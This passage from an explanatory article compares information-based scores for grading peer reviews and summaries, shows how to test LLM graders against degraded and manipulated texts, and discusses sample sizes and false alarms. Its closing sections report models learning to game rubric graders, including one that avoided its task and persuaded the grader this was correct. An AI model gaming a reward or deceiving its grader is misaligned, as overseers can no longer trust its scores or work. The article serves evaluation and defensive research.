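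The results also depend on which model shortens the reviews. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.2 90B, the abstract-only d shrank to −0.078 for GEM and −0.327 for GEM-S. Padding the reviews or having Llama rephrase them now raised both scores by 0.11 to 0.16. GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades for student reviews fell from about 0.43 to 0.27. The researchers expect better models to shorten reviews more accurately, which should make the scores more reliable.

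Another result is harder to reconcile with the theory. The researchers trained the small Llama model on reviews of 1,000 other ICLR papers to improve its probability estimates. Better estimates should have made the scores more sensitive to missing information, but the abstract-only d shrank to −0.355 for GEM-S and to −0.043 for GEM, which was no longer significant.

### Asking whether two texts have the same source

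GEM needs the probability of every token, which many commercial models don't reveal. Robertson and Koyejo developed a score called TVD-MI that needs only a model's verdict. They show the model two texts and ask whether the texts appear to come from the same source. Some pairs really do, and others are mismatched on purpose. The score is

TVD-MI = true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1

The score is the true-positive rate (the share of same-source pairs that the model labels "same source") plus the true-negative rate (the share of mismatched pairs that it labels "mismatched"), minus 1. If the model labels 90% of same-source pairs and 80% of mismatched pairs correctly, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If a reviewer's comments are so generic that the model labels every pair "same source", the score is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

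The name refers to total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it has a maximum, and Robertson and Koyejo prove that this matters when data are limited. Without assumptions about how the texts are distributed, a sample of N pairs can certify ordinary mutual information only up to about log(2kN²), where 1/k is an extra chance of error. For 300 pairs and a 5% extra chance of error, the limit is about 15. So 300 pairs alone could not establish the GEM averages of nearly 50, which depend on Llama's probabilities being right.

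With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, TVD-MI separated the average scores of good-faith and problematic texts on all ten tasks described earlier. The d was 1.82 for ICLR reviews and at least 3 for the other nine tasks. In the test on single sources, the AUC was 0.70 to 0.77 for translations and summaries, but 0.544 for ICLR reviews, which is barely better than guessing.

The average scores for some of the texts show where the trouble lies.

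| Text | News summaries | ICLR reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.636 | 0.818 |
| Faithful | 0.702 | 0.901 |
| Facts or results altered | 0.371 | 0.893 |
| Low-effort | 0.386 | 0.894 |
| Hints of a conspiracy added | 0.623 | – |
| Method misdescribed | – | 0.758 |

Altering the facts in a news summary cut its score by almost half. In peer reviews, altered results and low effort made almost no difference to the score, and both kinds of review scored higher than the real ones. This may be partly because one model wrote all the reviews except the human ones, and shared habits may have made the model's reviews look more closely related.

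Robertson and Koyejo attribute the weak result to compression and suggest adjusting the method for each field. A review is about a twentieth of the paper's length, so two careful reviewers may keep quite different information. Another likely cause is that the question is too easy, because a review only has to mention the paper's topic to show which paper it is about. The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues supports this explanation. TVD-MI fell by 8.98 spreads when they replaced ICLR reviews with reviews of other papers, but only by 0.12, which was not significant, when they used surface reports instead.

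### Checking the reference one statement at a time

Xu and colleagues made the question harder by splitting the reference review into separate statements. A model then checks whether the candidate review supports each one. It also checks statements from reviews of unrelated papers, four for each candidate in most of the experiments. The score is the share of statements from the reference review that the candidate supports minus the share of unrelated statements it supports.

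Suppose that the paper is about traffic forecasting and the unrelated review is of a paper about proteins.

| Statement in the reference review | Thin review supports it | Informed review supports it |
|---|---|---|
| *Matched:* The paper is clearly written | Yes | No |
| *Matched:* It needs more datasets | Yes | Yes |
| *Matched:* The gain disappears on the largest road network | No | Yes |
| *Matched:* The proof assumes bounded noise | No | Yes |
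| *Unrelated:* The paper is clearly written | Yes | No |
| *Unrelated:* It needs more datasets | Yes | Yes |
| *Unrelated:* Test proteins also appear in the training data | No | No |
| *Unrelated:* The energy term is never explained | No | No |

The thin review supports two of the four matched statements and two of the four unrelated ones, so it scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The informed review scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Generic comments don't raise the score on average, because they fit other papers about equally well.

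The researchers compared this score with GEM and TVD-MI on seven datasets. The last four rows of the table show rank correlations with human ratings.

| | GEM | TVD-MI | Statement-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation tests failed, out of 37 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Manipulation tests failed, out of 30 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviews of student proposals | 0.475 | 0.042 | 0.468 |
| Second set of student reviews | 0.460 | 0.286 | 0.201 |
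| News summaries | 0.138 | 0.140 | 0.208 |
| Answers to health questions | 0.113 | 0.110 | 0.228 |

TVD-MI's perfect record on manipulation means little, because it also missed 15 of the 37 degradations, and a score that often misses changes in the text is hard to inflate. The statement-level score is more impressive because it did well on both kinds of test. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the judgements for this score, but failed 20 of the 30 manipulation tests when it graded quality directly. Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the improvement came from the design of the score, not the model.

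The statement-level score failed three times, all on surface reports of news summaries and answers, which may not have been worse than the originals. Unlike the statement-level score, GEM also failed to mark down the surface reports of ICLR papers, although it had marked down abstract-only reviews in 2024. GEM-S, which was designed for this problem, was not tested.

These counts record only whether a change was statistically significant, not how large it was. In the second set of student reviews, deleting every other sentence lowered the statement-level score by only 0.25 spreads. GEM's failures on manipulation were also small. Rephrasing raised its scores for ICLR reviews by 0.07. Xu and colleagues suggest that GEM failed this time because their new instructions let the model reorganise a review as well as polish it, which may have made the review easier to match with the reference.

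### Lower agreement with people

The best LLM grader had a higher correlation with human ratings on all four datasets, from 0.32 to 0.63. Some of that gap may count in the information scores' favor, because people also reward padding and a score that ignores it will agree with them less. But that can hardly explain the information scores' correlations of 0.11 to 0.23 on news summaries and health answers. Xu and colleagues note that these scores seem to suit peer review better than the other tasks. They also note that random variation adds noise to the model's verdicts, the way it splits a reference into statements, and the choice of unrelated references. They propose repeating each step and averaging the results.

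The theory doesn't guarantee a useful score either. The researchers tried 12 ways of estimating mutual information, and four of them correlated negatively with the instructor's grades for reviews of student proposals. They then ran the degradation and manipulation tests on three versions, the one with the best overall correlations from each of three groups, so the robustness results apply only to those three.

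### Correct points that nobody else made

Suppose one reviewer finds a fatal error in a proof and the other misses it. The discovery is the most valuable comment in either review, but the statement-level score gives no credit for it because it supports none of the other reviewer's statements. If both reviewers misunderstand the proof in the same way, the score rewards both for the mistake. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their method measures "information shared with peers, not correctness". They recommend using it alongside the judgement of people who know the field, not as a ranking on its own.

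They also reply that a minority opinion need not receive a lower score. This is plausible for an overall verdict, because a reviewer who wants to reject a paper can still discuss the same experiments as one who wants to accept it, so each review will help predict the other. The reply is less reassuring for an observation that appears in only one review. Using several references increases the chance that someone else made the same point, but it can't help when one reviewer catches an error that everyone else missed.

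*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) gives another way to avoid favouring the consensus. Respondents also predict how others will answer, and an answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. An honest answer can therefore score well even if few people give it. The method would be hard to apply to peer review, because reviewers would have to predict each other's comments, and three or four reviews are too few to show that a comment is surprisingly common.

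The statement-level score can also miss fabricated content, because it checks whether the candidate supports what the reference says and has no penalty for anything else the candidate contains. A reviewer who makes three sound points and invents a fourth can keep full credit for the first three. The score can show that a writer knew little about the paper, but finding an invented result still requires checking the source.

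### References that are neither independent nor informed

These scores assume that one review helps predict another only because both writers studied the same source. Two reviews by the same chatbot also share its habits. If both are written from the abstract, each may predict the other very well, including the chatbot's usual generic complaints. Xu and colleagues warned in 2024 that if every reviewer submitted a GPT-4o review, their method might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score. They say the references must therefore include original information from people, which is becoming harder to ensure as more reviewers use LLMs.

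An uninformed reference is also harmful when a person wrote it. If the second reviewer wrote only that the paper is clear and needs more datasets, a careful review has almost nothing to match. Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest using panels of experts, debates or combined answers from several models as richer references. Expert panels would cost more, and combined model answers could bring back the shared habits that make model-written references unreliable.

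### Padding with details from the source

A writer who has the paper can also raise the score by copying from it. Listing every dataset, setting and result would make the review more likely to overlap with another one, even if the list is useless to the authors. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the writer is adding information from the paper instead of rewording an existing review.

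Robertson and Koyejo say they did not test writers who deliberately maximise overlap in this way, but they did test a simpler trick by inserting short codes derived from the source into summaries of Reddit stories. The codes gave readers no useful information, but they raised the average TVD-MI score by 0.113 and lowered the AUC from 0.772 to 0.714. The researchers note that TVD-MI has a maximum, which limits how far anyone can inflate it, but they accept that a padded text could still score higher than a better one. They suggest rules for each task, more demanding questions for the model or a separate check of quality.

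GEM is probably less vulnerable to copied details because it removes most of them before scoring. GEM-S can also discount the strengths and weaknesses that a paper's authors state themselves, by giving the model a summary of them along with the abstract. Xu and colleagues did this in the comparison mentioned earlier. But someone has to decide in advance which information is too easy to deserve credit, and a reviewer can still copy whatever the summary leaves out.

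## How to test a grader before relying on it

A test is informative only if it uses the same model, instructions and source material as the real grading, because changing any of these can greatly affect the scores. The test texts should also resemble the real ones. Graders that caught thin reviews of student proposals missed thin reviews of conference papers.

The three checks in the August 2026 study by Xu and colleagues are a good starting point. A grader's scores should agree with human ratings of ordinary texts, fall when a text loses information, and not rise when someone changes a text without adding information.

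For the first check, the tester collects human ratings, averages them for each text and calculates their rank correlation with the grader's scores. The raters need access to the source, or they may reward the same surface features as the grader. It also helps to know how well the raters agree, because a correlation of 0.5 is respectable if two experts agree at 0.5 but poor if they agree at 0.9. With 165 texts, as in one of the study's sets of student reviews, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.61, so a small lead over another grader may be due to chance.

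### Six ways to remove information

For the second check, Xu and colleagues use six degradations.

| Degradation | What the tester does | What it suggests if the score doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Swaps the text for a real one about a different source | The grader ignores whether the text fits its subject |
| Sentence deletion | Deletes every other sentence but keeps the headings | The grader misses even visible gaps |
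| Deletion and completion | Makes the same cuts, then has a model fill the gaps from what is left | The grader gives filler the same credit as content |
| Surface report | Has a model write a new text from the abstract, the opening or the question | The grader accepts a plausible text by a writer who never saw the source |
| Severe compression | Summarises the text in, say, a tenth of its length | The grader rewards the gist and ignores evidence and caveats |
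| Reversed verdict | Turns acceptance into rejection, or praise into criticism, but keeps the structure and topic | The grader responds to the topic and format, not to what the text claims |

The surface report is the hardest of the six. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini each took 37 degradation tests. Together, they failed 14 of the 111. Twelve failures were on surface reports, some of which may not have been worse than the originals. The other two were on health answers whose gaps had been refilled. A tester who left out surface reports would have concluded that these graders were almost faultless.

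A grader that only rewards length will pass two of the other tests, deletion and compression, because both shorten the text. After severe compression of ICLR reviews, Sonnet's scores fell by 0.96 spreads, while those of BLEU, the old word-counting measure, fell by 3.78. BLEU's larger drop doesn't make it the better judge of reviews, since its scores had a correlation of −0.33 with human ratings on one set of student reviews. Reversing a review's verdict may not make the review worse, because if the original reviewer was wrong to reject the paper, the reversed review may be closer to the truth.

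The third check is meant to change only style, length or tone, so someone should read a sample of the altered texts to confirm that their content is the same.

For both kinds of test, the tester should also count failed edits. When an editing request failed repeatedly, Xu and colleagues' system left the text unchanged. This prevents crashes, but each unchanged text pulls the average change in score towards zero, which makes degradation tests harder to pass and manipulation tests easier.

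### Separating missing information from a change of writer

Comparing a human review with a model's surface report, as the 2024 experiment did, changes both the writer and the information. These hypothetical scores show how misleading that comparison can be.

| Writer | Read the whole paper | Read only the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Language model | 7.4 | 6.4 |

Here the grader takes off one point for missing information, whoever the writer is, and adds 1.4 points for a model's writing. A tester who compared only the human review of the whole paper (6.0) with the model's abstract-only review (6.4) would see the score rise by 0.4 and might conclude that the grader does not penalize missing information. Comparing the two scores in the bottom row shows the one-point penalty.

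The tester should have the same model write both versions, one from the full source and one from the thin source. The model writing the thin version should not have access to the full source, unlike the low-effort writer in the study by Robertson and Koyejo. It is also better to choose sources published after the model's training data ends. Otherwise the thin version may draw on the full paper from the training data.

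Both versions need the same instructions, format and target length. If their lengths differ by more than about 10%, the tester can ask for a new version. If the form requires comments on every section, the tester could add a second set of thin texts whose writer is allowed to leave sections blank. This would help show whether the grader is penalising missing information or fabricated content.

The tester then has to confirm that the thin version is worse. Ideally, experts who have read the source compare the two versions without knowing which is which.

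Asking questions about the source is an easier check. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses such questions to train models to answer medical questions. A language model turns facts from the reference material into multiple-choice questions, and a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, tries to answer them using only the text under test. Fan and Yoon discard any question the small model can answer without the text. A tester could write similar questions about the body of a paper and check that the full version helps the small model more than the thin one does. This would confirm that the thin version lacks information, but not that the criticisms in the full version are sound.

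### How many texts the test needs

Before choosing the number of texts, the tester has to decide how small an effect is worth detecting. For a comparison of paired scores, the approximate number of pairs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here δ is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size (its power). For δ = 0.2, this gives 7.84 / 0.04 = 196 pairs. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pairs.

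This δ is not the same as d, which divides by the spread of the scores themselves. If the scores have the same spread before and after, and r is the correlation between them, then

δ = d / √(2(1 − r))

A text's score usually correlates closely with the score of a lightly edited version. With r = 0.8, about 78 pairs are enough to detect a d of 0.2. A surface report is a completely new text, so its score may correlate only weakly with the original's, and with r = 0, detecting the same d requires 392 pairs. Xu and colleagues used roughly 200 texts per setting for their larger datasets, which at r = 0 gives only about an even chance of detecting a d of 0.2. A grader could therefore score surface reports slightly lower and still fail the test.

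These numbers apply only if the pairs are independent. Three reviews of the same paper provide less information than three reviews of different papers, so it is safer to use one per paper. Running many tests also produces some failures by chance. In 30 manipulation tests at the 5% level, a grader with no weakness would fail one or two on average. *Judging a Review by its Cover* corrects for this by dividing the 5% by its 29 measures. At that stricter level, a test that needed 196 pairs needs about 395.

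### What a result near zero means

A tiny, statistically insignificant change in a grader's average score is not good evidence that the score really rose or fell. The grader therefore fails a degradation test, where its score should have fallen, but passes a manipulation test, where its score should not have risen.

A small sample makes a grader look worse at detecting degraded text and better at resisting manipulation. With 20 texts, almost any grader could seem immune to manipulation. Showing that a grader resists manipulation requires an equivalence test like the one in the rewriting study, which looks for evidence that the shift in scores is smaller than a chosen margin. If the true shift is zero and the margin is 0.2 standard deviations of the score changes, about 214 pairs of texts give an 80% chance of passing.

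### Planted faults and whole-text degradation

The six degradations alter a whole text, while a planted fault alters one place in it. Degrading the whole text better imitates the work of an uninformed writer, who lacks information throughout. Planted faults are better for finding out what a grader misses, because the tester knows what each fault is and where to find it. In *Time to REFLECT*, the annotators also checked that each edit introduced no other major fault. But some planted faults are too minor to deserve a lower score.

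Fan and Yoon ran a test that falls between the two. They took 1,000 answers that a grader had credited with meeting a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete all the content that met it, leaving the generic statements. As a control, they used GPT-5.5 to delete generic statements and leave the required content.

| Grader | Still gave credit without the required content | Still gave credit without generic statements |
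|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

In the control, the graders withdrew 5% to 7% of the credits even though the required content was still there. They withdrew credit more often when that content was deleted, but both still credited most of the answers that lacked it. The percentages depend on how thoroughly GPT-5.5 deleted the content, and some of the original credits may have been undeserved. Fan and Yoon also blame vaguely worded criteria, which a generic statement can seem to satisfy.

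One grader can detect more faults than another but lower scores less on average. Suppose grader A takes 0.1 points off 90 of 100 faulty texts, while grader B takes 3 points off 30 of them, and neither changes its other scores. A detects 90% of the faults and B detects 30%, but the average fall is 0.09 points for A and 0.9 for B. A is better for choosing between two versions of a text, while B is more useful for screening out texts below a cut-off, although it misses 70 of the 100. A tester should report how many scores fell, rose and stayed the same, along with the average change.

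### False alarms on genuine work

A grader that flags every text detects every fault, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. The fabrication check that caught 98% of invented papers also flagged 84% of real ones.

A low rate of wrong rejections can also hide a high rate of wrong acceptances. Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible graders with a panel of stronger models on medical rubrics. Only 1.0% of decisions by one grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly rejected a criterion that an answer had met, compared with 3.0% for GPT-5, but this was because Qwen rarely rejected anything. Another 37.1% of its decisions wrongly accepted a criterion, compared with 4.4% for GPT-5. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, concludes that rubric graders' mistakes are mostly wrong acceptances.

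The genuine texts in the test should include short, clumsy and unusual ones by people who know the subject, as a strict grader is most likely to flag these wrongly. The test also needs many genuine texts. If a grader raises no false alarms on 50 genuine reviews, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. At a conference with 10,000 genuine reviews, that would mean about 600 wrongly flagged reviews.

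### When writers learn what the grader rewards

All these tests use changes the tester thought of in advance. A model in training tries a huge number of answers and learns to repeat whatever scores well, including tricks nobody thought to test. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own tests and call for adaptive ones, in which an adversary searches for ways to raise the score without adding information.

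High agreement on a fixed test set doesn't show how well a grader will work when used to train other models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small graders to imitate a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A grader that used rubrics and scored answers directly reached an agreement of 0.90 with the stronger grader, where 1 is perfect. A smaller grader that reasoned before scoring reached 0.89. The researchers then trained other models with each grader. Those trained with the direct grader earned high scores from it but eventually poor ones from GPT-OSS-120B.

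Models trained with the reasoning grader scored well with both graders, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that one model had learned to avoid the task and persuade the grader that this was the right response. That model also did very well on a public benchmark with a different grader, GPT-4.1. A second LLM grader is therefore not enough of a safeguard, and someone has to read a sample of the highest-scoring texts.

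A model can also raise its score without fooling the grader about any single criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues used a rubric and a strong grader to train a model on medical questions. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of the questions, while the same judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on correctness or on leaving something out, so the rubric favored writers who included a lot without checking it.

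*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar split for a small model, Qwen3-4B. Training raised its score on detailed medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors wrote to test whether an answer gets the main decision right. A language model, not doctors, scored the answers on both sets of criteria.

Simple tests on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases had already shown the problem. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing changed it by about 1 point. An answer could therefore lose its main advice, gain an irrelevant term and score higher. Fixed tests can warn of such problems if they include the shortcuts a model is likely to learn in training. The researchers then grouped the criteria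 so that an answer earned credit only by meeting a whole group, and added conditions that cancelled the credit. After training with this rubric, the model scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, up from 26.0 with the earlier rubric but still well below the untrained model's score.

A short trial run may miss such problems. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which researchers planted eight biases in graders. Models in training began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A grader could therefore look safe at step 50 and fail later.

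In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, nine leading models changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts when they met fixed objections, and 62% to 91% when another model acted as an adaptive adversary and argued with them. These rates don't carry over to ordinary grading, because a submitted review can't argue back, but the gap shows how much a fixed test can understate a weakness.

The simplest adaptive test needs no training. A model writes 20 reviews of each paper from the abstract alone, and the tester keeps the one the grader scores highest. If scores for the same paper follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 20 will average about 0.93 points above the mean. A grader that deducts only half a point for missing information would then score this review above a typical informed one. The tester should also compare it with the best of 20 informed reviews, since some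 of the variation in scores will reflect real differences in quality.

Developers can also make the grader harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses an adversarial search to find and repair faults in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so that the rubric varies during training.

Whatever the defence, testing has to continue during training and include at least one measure that is not part of the reward. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a weak grader, the model's score on the separate HealthBench benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak grader's own scores did not indicate that training should stop.
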